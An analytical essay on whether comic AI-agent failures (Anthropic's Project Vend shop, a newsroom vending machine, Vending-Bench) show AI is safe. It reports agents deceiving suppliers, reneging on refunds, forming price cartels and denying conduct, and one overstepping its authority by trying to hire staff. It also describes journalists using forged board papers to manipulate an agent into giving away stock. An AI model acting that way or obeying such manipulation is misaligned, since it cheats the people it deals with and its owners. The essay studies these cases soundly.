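# Comic failures of AI agents as evidence against AI risk

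## The argument from failed agents to low risk

In 2025 Anthropic put a version of its AI model Claude in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout, and in about a month its net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800. In the Euronews article *AI was given one month to run a shop*, Davies presented the results as the reason "AI won't be taking your job just yet". In *The Morning After*, the newsletter of the technology site Engadget, Cooper responded to politicians and executives who expect AI to run the world within a few years by citing a model that could not run a vending machine.

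People who share stories about an AI agent failing at a simple task often conclude that AI poses little danger. This inference is the reassurance argument. People mean quite different things by it, and an agent's failure to run a shop could support only some of them.

### What an agent is

Anthropic's shopkeeper was an agent, which is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, a browser or a payment card. A chatbot only replies to messages. If it suggests a silly price for a can of cola, a person can ignore the suggestion, but an agent with access to the till can change the price itself.

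*Project Vend*, Anthropic's account of the shop, lists the tools that made Claude an agent: web search, email, a channel for talking to customers, control over the checkout prices and a place to keep notes. Claude needed the notes because the shop's full history would have exceeded the amount of text a model can take in at once. Researchers call this equipment scaffolding, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and procedures that developers build around a model to make it work as an agent. For example, connecting a calculator to a model that is poor at long multiplication improves its answers without changing the model itself.

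The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of the evidence by over 100 independent experts. It notes that agents work with much less human oversight, so people find it harder to step in before a mistake does harm.

### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the reassurance argument runs like this:

1. An AI agent failed at an easy task, such as running a small shop.
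2. A dangerous AI system would have to do much harder things.
3. So AI systems of this kind are not dangerous.

Lowry states the argument unusually openly in *AI Plotting Global Takeover?*, an essay for the Law School Admission Council. Until AI can suggest a purchase that he has not already searched for, he writes, "I won't waste a moment worrying about it taking over the world". His examples are systems that pick adverts and films, which are not agents, but the reasoning is similar. He also gives a reason to think takeover is the harder task. AI far outperforms people at chess and protein folding, which happen in limited spaces with clear rules, but physics and human interactions are much more complex.

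The argument assumes, without saying so, that tasks lie on a single scale of difficulty, so that a system that fails an easy task cannot do a hard one. Current AI does not fit that picture well. Bengio and colleagues call its capabilities "jagged". In 2025 AI systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, while leading systems still had trouble counting the objects in an image. In one competition an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The assumption still has some merit, because a system that escaped human control would probably have to follow a plan for a long time, and running a shop tests that ability.

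*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that humanity may respond to advanced AI so incompetently that a system would need little skill to cause a disaster. In one of its examples, a coding error at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reversed the reward signal in a training run. Human raters had given sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and found out only when the run was over. The result was embarrassing but far from catastrophic, so it is weak support for the essay's larger thesis, though it does show that a bad result can occur without any cleverness from the model.

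An agent may fail because it cannot do the job or for some other reason, and researchers distinguish capability from propensity. Capability is what a system can do when it is well set up and tries. A model that can write a working program has that capability even when nobody asks for one. Propensity is what a system tends to do when it has the choice. A model that could refuse a discount but nearly always grants it has a propensity to give in. Anthropic suspected such a propensity in its shop, where Claude's training as a helpful assistant may have made it far too willing to agree to customers' requests.

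Elicitation means trying to get a model to show its full capability through scaffolding, prompting or training. A very basic example is asking a model to work through a maths problem step by step before it answers. Anthropic thought that many of the shop's mistakes came from missing scaffolding, and reported that better elicitation had brought rapid improvement in other domains. The company sells Claude, so it has an interest in that diagnosis. But if the diagnosis is even partly right, the model's performance in the shop is a lower bound on its capability and gives little evidence of the upper limit.

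### Dangerous in what way

"Dangerous" covers several kinds of risk. Misuse is deliberate harm by a person using AI, for instance to write scam messages or malware. An accident is unintended harm, as when someone relies on a fact the system invented or faulty code it produced. Loss of control is when AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people cannot readily stop them.

A failed AI-run shop is a small accident, so it is a reason to worry more about accidents. Anthropic saw it this way and warned that wider use of AI-run businesses would raise the stakes of similar mishaps. When someone misuses a model, they can supply the judgement it lacks. Criminal groups were already using general-purpose AI in their operations when Bengio and colleagues wrote.

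The argument is strongest against loss of control, where the system would have to manage without a competent human behind it. Even there, it mainly addresses one of the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues name for such a scenario: the system has the capabilities to undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to do so. An agent's poor performance in running a shop for a month is evidence about its capability, but it is little evidence about its propensity and no evidence about how much access people will give such systems.

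### Not now, not soon, not ever

The conclusion also doesn't specify a time period. The claim that AI systems are not dangerous could refer to the present, the next few years or all time, and each version needs a further premise beyond the shop's failure.

The conclusion "not dangerous now" follows only if the agent that failed fairly represents the best systems in use, properly equipped. Bengio and colleagues lent support to this conclusion for loss of control. They judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, partly because agents reliably failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. However, their evidence dates from before December 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents rapidly becoming more powerful and more common, with a growing number of incidents. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran Anthropic's shop in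 the spring of 2025, so its performance there is poor evidence of what agents can do in late 2026.

The conclusion "not dangerous soon" requires the premise that the faults will take a long time to fix. Earlier sceptics had a similar premise about pace. A Scientific American article argued that AI had developed much more slowly than predicted, which left time to build in checks at each stage. It quoted Andrew Ng, then a vice president of Baidu, who compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has set foot there.

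The shop makes that premise harder to defend. Anthropic saw "clear paths to improvement" for most of the failures and concluded that AI middle-managers were plausibly on the horizon. Its second report that December, *Project Vend* (2025), described the capabilities of language models as increasing at "a breathless pace". Lukas Petersson co-founded Andon Labs, the AI safety company that ran the shop with Anthropic. He told Fortune (2026) that after six months the machine was doing so well that it had become a bit boring, and that a year on he did not think humans could do much better. Petersson was describing his own firm's project at a business summit, and "much better" is a loose measure. Still, anyone who infers "not soon" from the original failure has to explain why a fault should count as lasting when the operators say they largely overcame it within a year.

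The claim that AI will never be dangerous depends on a permanent limit on what machines can do. Mind Matters' *Machines cannot take over* (2019) lists such limits, beginning with an argument from the computer scientist Robert J. Marks. Some experts hold a version of this view too. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who argue that AI will never develop the capabilities for catastrophe, alongside others who expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The shop has no bearing on whether these arguments are sound. One model's failures over one month cannot establish a limit on every later machine, and a person who already believes in the limit does not need those failures as evidence.

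### Jobs, competence and catastrophe

Headlines also mix in two other reassurances, that jobs are safe and that today's agents are incompetent. Davies's line was about jobs. PC Gamer concluded from the same shop that AI "isn't ready for such roles. Not yet, at least", which is a claim only about current competence. Other writers group different worries together. Tech.co's *Don’t Worry, Artificial Intelligence Is Still Pretty Stupid*, published in 2017, predates the current kind of agent. It opens with crashed self-driving cars, lost jobs, a ruined economy and the enslavement of the human race, and gives the answer in its title to all of them. Lowry calls the worry about takeover "or even putting many people out of jobs" misplaced or premature. In the same essay he is certain that authoritarian societies will use AI to repress parts of their populations, so he accepts a serious misuse risk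 while dismissing the rest.

People can still lose their jobs to clumsy agents. As Anthropic pointed out, firms may adopt imperfect AI in some cases if it competes with human performance at a lower cost. Employment data is better evidence on job losses than agents' failures are. Bengio and colleagues found studies from the United States and Denmark that showed no effect on overall employment, and several others that showed declining employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

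An agent's competence also doesn't determine whether it could contribute to a catastrophe. A reliable agent could replace many shop managers without endangering anyone's life, while a model too unreliable to handle a shop's money might still help a criminal write malware. Readers who worry less about catastrophe after reading a vending machine story have usually read only about how competently an agent ran one shop at one time.

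### When a funny story counts as the argument

Many people laughed at the shop without making any argument. In *Project Vend*, the programmer Simon Willison introduced it as "what could possibly go wrong?" news, then described its instructions and tools and drew no conclusion about danger. In its own account, Anthropic captioned a picture of the shop "The future as a mini-fridge". It also warned that criminals could use money-making agents to finance their activities, and that more autonomous systems might one day have reason to acquire resources without human oversight.

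A text makes the reassurance argument only if it infers low danger from failure. Lowry's essay does this for recommendation software. Davies and PC Gamer do not, since they draw conclusions only about jobs and competence. Cooper is a borderline case. He sets the grand predictions beside the vending machine and closes with a joke about AI "turning us all into paperclips", an allusion to a thought experiment in which a machine harms everyone by pursuing a trivial goal. Readers may well conclude that the danger is low, but Cooper does not say so.

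Each of these writers also chose which story to tell, and that choice affects what an audience can learn from it. Filtered evidence consists of true reports that reach the audience only because someone chose them over others. A restaurant that frames its five best reviews displays nothing false, but a customer who reads them learns little about the other two hundred. In *Prepare for That Stupid World*, Ploum (2025) makes a similar charge about a later story, in which the Wall Street Journal let an Anthropic chatbot run a vending machine. He calls the story advertising for both companies, with the message that AI is "not really good but funny" and needs improving. Part of his evidence is that the video flatters the journalists, which is weak proof of intent. But an editor with no bad intent, who picks the funniest failure of the month because people will read it, filters the evidence just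 as thoroughly. How much the story should change a reader's estimate of the danger depends on how it was chosen and on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such a failure if AI is dangerous divided by its probability if AI is not.

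## Claude's office shop and newsroom vending machine in 2025

Anthropic and Andon Labs named the office shop Project Vend and called its agent Claudius, to tell it apart from ordinary uses of Claude. Andon Labs had already tested models on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, and the partners wanted to see how the results would carry over to a real business. Anthropic reported on the project in June and December 2025. In the week of the December report, the Wall Street Journal described how its reporters had talked another machine into giving away its stock.

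### The first month

Claudius's instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products. It started with $1,000 and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Anthropic's chart of the shop's net worth runs from 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. Claudius chose the stock, and Anthropic's employees sent it requests and complaints on Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesalers without telling Claudius, whose email tool could not send real emails.

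Claudius did some of the work well. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. It started a pre-order service after another employee suggested one. It refused when employees tried to order illegal goods, including methamphetamine.

The shop's steepest fall in value came from an order that began as a joke. An employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, and colleagues joined in. TIME, which got the story from Anthropic before publication, reported that Claudius ordered around 40 cubes and sold most of them at a loss. Claudius had quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost.

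Claudius also missed chances to make a profit. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, on a citrus fruit, from $2.50 to $2.95. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to the shop had the same drink for free. For a time it told customers to send their payments to an account that did not exist.

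Kevin Troy, who worked on the project at Anthropic, told TIME that employees often got discounts from Claudius by appealing to fairness, for example by complaining that a colleague had a discount code and they did not. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish the codes, but within days it was offering them again.

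The return of the discounts was a failure of long-horizon coherence, which is an agent's ability to keep to its goal and its facts over days or weeks of work. A much odder failure of the same kind began on 31 March, when Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' home address.

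The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model cannot wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described an invented meeting in which security told it that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. After that it returned to normal. Anthropic could not explain what had triggered the episode, but acknowledged that parts of the setup were deceptive. For example, Claudius's instructions said it was using email when it was actually using Slack.

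Claudius refused $100 for a $15 drink and invented a payment account without anyone tricking it, so these were simply failures at running a shop. By contrast, it gave discounts when customers pressed for them.

### What Anthropic concluded

Anthropic considered a small shop a good preliminary test of whether AI can manage money and goods. It wrote that failure would suggest people would not yet hand businesses over to AI the way some programmers already handed over their coding. Claudius failed that test, and Anthropic said it would not hire the agent.

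In the same report, Anthropic forecast AI middle managers on the assumption that most of these faults could be fixed. It suggested stronger prompts to resist requests for discounts, better search tools, and software for keeping track of customers. In the longer term, developers could train a model by rewarding sound business decisions. The verdict on Claudius was about a model in spring 2025, so it is compatible with a forecast about that model's successors. But in June the forecast was based on Anthropic's own judgement, and readers had no way to check it.

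### How others retold the story

TIME reported that Anthropic's researchers took the experiment to show that AI "won't take your job just yet". Anthropic's report contains no such statement. It says that AI managers might replace existing jobs or might create a new category of business.

Davies's Euronews article has almost the same line about jobs as the TIME article, which was probably one of its sources. Both articles say the failures are probably fixable "within a short span of time", a phrase that isn't in Anthropic's report. Both also quote Anthropic's remark about competing with humans at a lower cost but leave out its last words, "in some cases", which makes the forecast bolder than it was.

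Other articles included less of the forecast. PC Gamer's *Anthropic tasked an AI with running a vending machine in its offices* reported Anthropic's view that AI systems might soon be telling people what to order and stock, and ended by warning companies that language models could cause them serious trouble. Al-Sibai, in *Anthropic Let an AI Agent Run a Small Shop*, mentioned the plan to improve the scaffolding but left out the prediction about middle managers, and took the project to show how bad AI is at managing things in the real world. Al-Sibai also wrote that Claudius seemingly became obsessed with metal cubes, although the demand came from employees who were enjoying the joke.

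An item on the discussion site Pipedot that mocks predictions of AI running the world is a repost of Cooper's newsletter, which dates from around 1 July 2025, a few days after Anthropic's report. Cooper tells the story in two short paragraphs and changes it in several places:

- The shop "lost a ton of money", when it had lost a little over $200.
- Claudius bought tungsten cubes and gave them away. Anthropic mentions a free cube, but the main losses came from cubes that Claudius sold below cost.
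- Anthropic called the experiment "a great success". In fact it wrote that Claudius had made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully.

The last of these is part of a joke, but readers who saw only the repost couldn't easily tell what Anthropic had really concluded. Cooper left out the forecast.

| Retelling | Anthropic's forecast | Reassurance offered |
|---|---|---|
| TIME | Kept | Jobs are safe for now |
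| Davies | Kept | Jobs are safe for now |
| The Decoder | Kept, without the term "middle managers" | None |
| PC Gamer | Kept in part | AI is not yet competent |
| Al-Sibai | Dropped, apart from the better scaffolding | AI is not competent |
| Cooper | Dropped | AI will not be running the world soon (implied) |
| Willison | Dropped | None |

Seven retellings are too few to represent the coverage as a whole, but these don't fit the theory that writers reassured readers by leaving out the forecast. TIME and Davies offered the clearest reassurance about jobs, and both reported the forecast. Davies's article, however, puts the reassurance directly under the headline and the forecast at the very end, so many readers probably saw only the reassurance. None of the seven claimed outright that AI poses little danger.

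### The second phase

By the time of its December report, Anthropic had upgraded Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then to Sonnet 4.5. The business had also added a second machine in San Francisco and expanded to the company's offices in New York and London.

Several of the new tools addressed faults from the spring. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, which made it less likely to sell at a loss. It could compare suppliers in a web browser, keep records on its customers and collect payment before placing an order. It still could not pay suppliers, so a human had to approve each purchase.

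Anthropic found that making Claudius follow procedures was one of the most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius had answered requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, Anthropic prompted it to research both before replying, so customers paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were realistic. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the second phase went on.

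The improvement gives some support to the June forecast. Anthropic had not trained a model specially for shopkeeping, so the gains came from newer general models and better scaffolding. It is impossible to tell from the report how much each contributed, because Anthropic kept changing both during the trial.

Adding a manager helped much less. Anthropic made a second agent, Seymour Cash, the chief executive, to set targets for Claudius and stop the giveaways. In one message, Cash congratulated Claudius on a day's revenue of $408.75 and urged it to "build the empire". Cash also reported sales of $2,649.20 against a quarterly target of $15,000, but gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

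After Cash arrived as chief executive, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash also approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which reduced revenue just as discounts did. On some nights the two agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money in spite of Cash. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, so it had many of the same blind spots.

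A third agent, Clothius, designed T-shirts, hats and other merchandise, and many of its products made a decent profit. Anthropic attributed this partly to the clear division of work between Clothius and Claudius. Clothius even sold some tungsten cubes at a profit, which became easier after Andon Labs bought a machine to engrave them.

Several of the remaining failures were serious:

- **Onions.** An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both Claudius and Cash were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a US law of 1958 bans such contracts.
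- **Theft.** An employee reported that people were taking items without paying. Claudius tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone.
- **The election.** While staff were voting on a name for the chief executive, an employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed one suggestion. Claudius accepted this and eventually announced that a staff member called Mihir was the actual chief executive. The project's overseers had to take control back.

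The onion contract error came from a gap in legal knowledge. In the other two cases, Claudius was confused about who had the authority to make a decision, and the Journal's reporters exploited the same confusion.

### The newsroom machine

By late 2025, Anthropic's employees had spent months trying to trick Claudius and were losing interest. The company wanted new attackers in a place it did not control, so it put a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom.

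Wilkins writes in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine* that Claudius again started with $1,000. A human initially approved its orders, but later it could spend up to $80 at a time on its own. It was firm at first, telling one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions.

Its resistance weakened after the paper opened the Slack channel to about 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, took about 140 messages to persuade Claudius to hold an economic experiment in which everything would be free for two hours. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then made the giveaway permanent. According to FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025), he told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule, which he had invented, and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius cut every price to zero. Other reporters persuaded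 it to order wine, a live fish and the PlayStation it had refused to buy.

Seymour Cash ended the free promotion. Long responded with forged documents in which "the board" suspended Cash's powers and halted all for-profit sales. Cash resisted for a while and then gave in, and Claudius made everything free again. The trial ended after three weeks.

Accounts of the loss differ. Slashdot's headline was *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. Wilkins reports that Claudius was about $1,000 in debt, and Toohey (2025), in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, says it was more than $1,000 in the red. If the machine started with $1,000 and ended $1,000 in debt, it lost about $2,000 in total. "Over $1,000" is the safest description.

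### A security problem more than a trading problem

Writers also disagreed about the lesson. In *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025), WBUR advised listeners not to rush to hire an AI bot for the job. Wilkins went further, calling the technology "woefully underdeveloped for real-world economic tasks". Toohey's headline gave social engineering as the cause, meaning that people got into the system by deceiving whoever controlled it rather than by breaking its software. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an AI-generated entry in its database of AI incidents, also cites social engineering and lists robustness and digital security among the principles at stake.

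Social engineering explains the newsroom losses better than poor trading skill does. A shopkeeper who is bad at trading makes bad decisions even when the customers are honest, as Claudius did with the Irn-Bru. In the newsroom, Claudius set its prices to zero because people lied to it about the rules and about who was in charge. If a new shop assistant obeyed an official-looking letter from the board suspending all sales, the owner would probably first ask why nobody had checked the letter, since the mistake would have little to do with the assistant's grasp of pricing.

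The two problems also have different solutions. A lock in the checkout software might have saved the newsroom machine, but better market research would not have. If the lock had blocked any price below cost until a named manager approved it through a separate system, persuading Claudius would have achieved very little. Anthropic had deliberately added no new defences of this kind for the second phase.

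A reasonable objection to drawing this line is that every shop has some dishonest customers, so dealing with them is part of the job, and few human managers would have agreed to the free-for-all however many messages they received. The objection shows that Claudius was unfit to run a shop alone among people determined to cheat it, and WBUR's advice was sensible for anyone in that position. But it does not establish Wilkins's conclusion. About 70 journalists had access to the machine and many were trying to break it, so the trial could not show how Claudius would do with ordinary customers.

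FlowingData assumed that Anthropic had known what would happen, so it found the story a little less amusing. The assumption is plausible, since Anthropic had invited the reporters to find weaknesses. Logan Graham, who heads the team that stress-tests Anthropic's models, called the result "enormous progress". He was judging his own company's product, but he was comparing it with a shop that had lost money in the spring even without forged documents.

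A security failure is also less reassuring than a trading failure. Pricing cubes badly mostly harms the agent's owner, but a criminal could exploit an agent that obeys confident strangers, especially if it controls something more valuable than snacks. Claudius had refused dangerous requests in Anthropic's office, but it gave up its owner's money to people who used only chat messages and fake documents.

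### How much the profits change

The improved results in Anthropic's offices are the best evidence against the comic reading, in which Claude cannot run a vending machine. The business became profitable, but Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* raised the possibility that this was only because customers had grown tired of pressing for deals. Anthropic acknowledged that this fatigue had helped, and added that the staff had largely moved on to other tricks.

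The doubt is serious because the models, tools, prompts and customers all changed during the same months, and Anthropic did not report a trial in which equally determined customers faced the old shop and the new one. The newsroom came closest to a test with new opponents, and the machine lost its stock there. Anthropic had introduced Seymour Cash partly to prevent giveaways, but it only interrupted the one in the newsroom.

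But the profits show that Claudius could find goods, price them above cost and complete sales when people dealt with it in good faith. That was a large improvement on the spring, and most shops mainly serve ordinary buyers rather than investigative reporters. By December 2025 it was more accurate to say that Claude could run a vending machine with human help, as long as nobody tried very hard to cheat it. The claim that it could not run one was out of date.

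People gave the agents considerable help by delivering the goods, filling the shelves and rescuing them from bad deals. Anthropic's report does not make clear whether the profits account for that labour or for the cost of running the models. Anthropic also conceded that the business could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. The customers were also unusual because they worked for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and their favourite custom product was a stress ball with the company's name on it.

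Andon Labs has made stronger claims than Anthropic. Petersson's remark about the machine becoming boring refers to roughly this period. His company has a commercial interest in the claim because it advertises its own vending machine as "the first business run by an AI agent", according to *Will AI replace traditional vending*. The company has since moved on to larger shops and cafés.

The comic version was still circulating in 2026. Briefly's *Vending Machine Run by Claude More of a Disaster Than Previously Known* repeated a New Yorker writer's description of the office fridge, which contained Japanese cider and a mouldering bag of potatoes. The potatoes are a sign of poor stock control, but one look inside a fridge is weaker evidence than months of sales.

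A test in 2026 gives some idea of whether Andon Labs had fixed the weakness to manipulation. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 Fortune editors and reporters tried to break Vendo, a newer agent assigned to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to buy firearms and marijuana. It also rejected a letter on hotel notepaper, forged by one editor using Claude, that named senior Fortune staff and presented the request as official. A similar trick had worked in the newsroom, but one forged letter is a much milder attack than 140 messages followed by false board papers.

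Vendo had more trouble with the ordinary work. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when it had not bought them. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. Petersson said the agent was very good at a single task but got "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred in parallel.

One staff member also asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and it refused. A shop agent should ignore that instruction from a customer, just as Claudius should have ignored the forged board papers. Refusing its operators would be far more worrying, but the test didn't show whether Vendo would do that, because the request came from a customer.

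## The simulated vending business, from breakdowns to price cartels

Shortly before Claudius opened for business, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) described a simulated version of the same job. The two founders of Andon Labs wanted to explain why language models could beat most professional coders in programming contests, yet had not become the digital co-workers that people might have expected. One possible reason was that the models had trouble staying coherent over long tasks. To test this, Backlund and Petersson chose a business in which each step is easy and the hard part is keeping it going.

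They also had a safety reason. In many scenarios where AI becomes dangerous, it needs to acquire money, so a high score could be a sign of danger as well as usefulness.

### How the test works

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It finds products with a search engine, emails wholesalers to order them, and tries to sell them at a profit. Because it has no body, it gives instructions to a second agent, which stands in for a human worker and stocks the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash.

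The model can see only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or part of a word). It has a notepad and two databases for keeping track of anything older. Each action advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, and the model can also skip to the next morning.

The wholesalers and customers are simulated. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes the wholesalers' replies, using information about real companies. It also gives each product a usual price, a normal number of sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If the elasticity is −2, for example, a price 10% above the usual one cuts sales by about 20%. The program then adjusts the sales figure for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety of products in the machine, and adds some random noise.

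The score is the agent's final net worth, which is its cash, the money still in the machine and the wholesale value of its unsold stock. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times.

### The breakdowns

The most famous breakdown came in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run. The agent ordered stock and assumed it had arrived on the morning of the expected delivery date. When the second agent could not find the goods, Sonnet wrote to executives who did not exist and then announced that it was closing the business. The $2 fee kept leaving its account, a loss Sonnet put at $24, so it reported an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI. When an automatic message told it to continue its mission, it replied that the business was dead and that this was now a matter for law enforcement.

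Other models broke down in their own ways:

- **Claude 3.5 Haiku** accused a supplier of keeping its money without sending the goods. The supplier had sent them, but Haiku had checked its stock only once, before they arrived. It wrote every day with shorter and shorter deadlines, the last of them one second, and demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. It later threatened "total nuclear legal intervention".
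- **Gemini 2.0 Flash** decided that its business had failed and begged for something to do to save it from "existential dread". It then began to narrate its own story in the third person, noticed the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales.
- **o3-mini** forgot how to use its tools. It typed out what it was going to do instead of doing it, for about 1,300 messages.

Backlund and Petersson found that most of the failures began when the agent mistakenly thought an order had arrived. It then went off on a tangent instead of checking again later.

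"Vending-Bench" also tested whether the models failed because they had run out of memory. Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its memory filled up. Across the models, the correlation between the day memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, so a full memory does not explain much. In a separate trial with GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse.

The scores tell a less funny story than the transcripts:

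| Player | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 |
| Human (one person, one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 |

Sonnet, the model that wrote to the FBI, also had the highest average net worth. In its best run, it tracked the daily sales of each product and worked out that it sold more at weekends, which the human player never noticed. But it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, so an owner who hired it would have had a good chance of a healthy profit but also a substantial risk of the business failing.

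The human baseline is weak evidence about people in general, because it comes from one person who played for five hours. That person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played, which is plausible but untested. The five hours covered 67 simulated days, whereas o3-mini's longest run covered 222, so the human also had less time to earn. o3-mini's average lead of $63 over the human therefore means very little.

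### A longer test with competitors

Andon Labs released a harder version later in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to cheat the agent. The main score is now the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, because agents in the second have more time to earn money and face different obstacles.

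The firm also created a multiplayer version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which each agent runs its own machine at the same location. The agents can email one another, trade goods and send money. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the agents in a July 2026 round knew that their competitors were AI systems but not which models they were, because they went by human names.

Competition gives an agent new ways to make money, including some that a regulator would punish. It also makes scores harder to interpret, because an agent's income depends on whom it plays against. *AutoVend* (2026), which presents a newer vending test, cautions that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. To learn why, someone has to read records of what the agents wrote and did. For the 2026 results, Andon Labs did most of that reading and chose which excerpts to publish.

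### Opus 4.6 and the first cartel

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, a year after the original paper. Its average final balance was $8,017.59, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a summary of Andon Labs' findings on a site for Claude users. The previous record was $5,478.16, set by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The agent had started with $500, so its profit was about $7,500, not the $8,017 reported by BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper.

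Opus 4.6 made some of this money dishonestly. It promised a customer called Bonnie a $3.50 refund for an expired Snickers bar and then decided not to pay. In its review of the year, it listed "Refund Avoidance" as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. It got a 40% price cut from one supplier after falsely claiming to buy exclusively from them, and it made up competing offers in negotiations.

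In the Arena, Opus 4.6 persuaded all three competitors to join a price cartel, with standard items at $2.50 and water at $3. When GPT-5.2 ran short of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it goods at markups of 22% to 75%. Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, and Futurism reports that it denied this several simulated months later. The $8,017 score came from the test without competitors, so the cartel did not contribute to it.

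Many news reports changed tone. Manthorpe's (2026) Sky News story, *Claude Opus 4.6*, recalled the "hilarious failure" of Claude's office shop and suggested that we might want to worry about how the new model had succeeded. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* called Opus 4.6 a "very ruthless, but successful, capitalist". Both articles presented the result as a pass, although Backlund and Petersson had set no pass mark.

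One series of tests therefore produced comic evidence in 2025 and alarming evidence in 2026. About a year after the FBI report, agents in these tests could stick to a goal. That is a serious problem for the "not soon" version of the reassurance argument, which depends on such faults lasting for many years.

Opus 4.6 showed that an agent could pursue a goal for a simulated year and would deceive others when doing so was profitable. Someone worried about loss of control would look for both behaviors, but here they appeared on a very small scale. An agent that overcharges for water in a simulation is far from escaping human control, so the new results are not evidence of catastrophe.

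There are also good reasons to doubt that the misconduct shows how the model would behave elsewhere. Its instructions were to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. People bluff at poker without being dishonest in the rest of their lives, and a model might treat a business game the same way. Opus 4.6 also seems to have realised it was in a simulation, since it wrote about "in-game time". If it believed Bonnie did not exist, its refusal to pay her is weaker evidence about how it would treat a real customer.

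Andon Labs itself was not particularly concerned, partly for this reason. It did worry that training may encourage such tactics, because developers are moving from training models as helpful assistants towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for achieving goals.

Anthropic's overall assessment was also less alarming than the headlines. Its safety report on the model, the *System Card* (2026), described Opus 4.6 as well-aligned, meaning that it generally behaved as its developers intended. It misbehaved at a similar rate to its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But Inc. quotes Andon Labs as saying that Opus 4.6 "took concerning actions more often than prior models". Both can be true, because Anthropic judged the model over a wide range of situations, while Andon Labs judged it in a competition for money, where there is more incentive to cheat.

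### GPT-5.5 wins more cleanly

In April 2026 Andon Labs tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against Claude Opus 4.7. Both received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. GPT-5.5 paid all of them, while Opus 4.7 paid none. Opus 4.7 also made up quotes when it negotiated with suppliers, whereas GPT-5.5 cited real prices. GPT-5.5 still made more money in the Arena. Its main misconduct was taking part in price cartels.

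This result weakens the objection about the instructions. GPT-5.5 was also told to do whatever it took, and it behaved much better, so the wording cannot fully explain what Opus 4.7 did, though it may have contributed. It seems that the instruction permitted ruthless tactics and that the models differed in how readily they used them.

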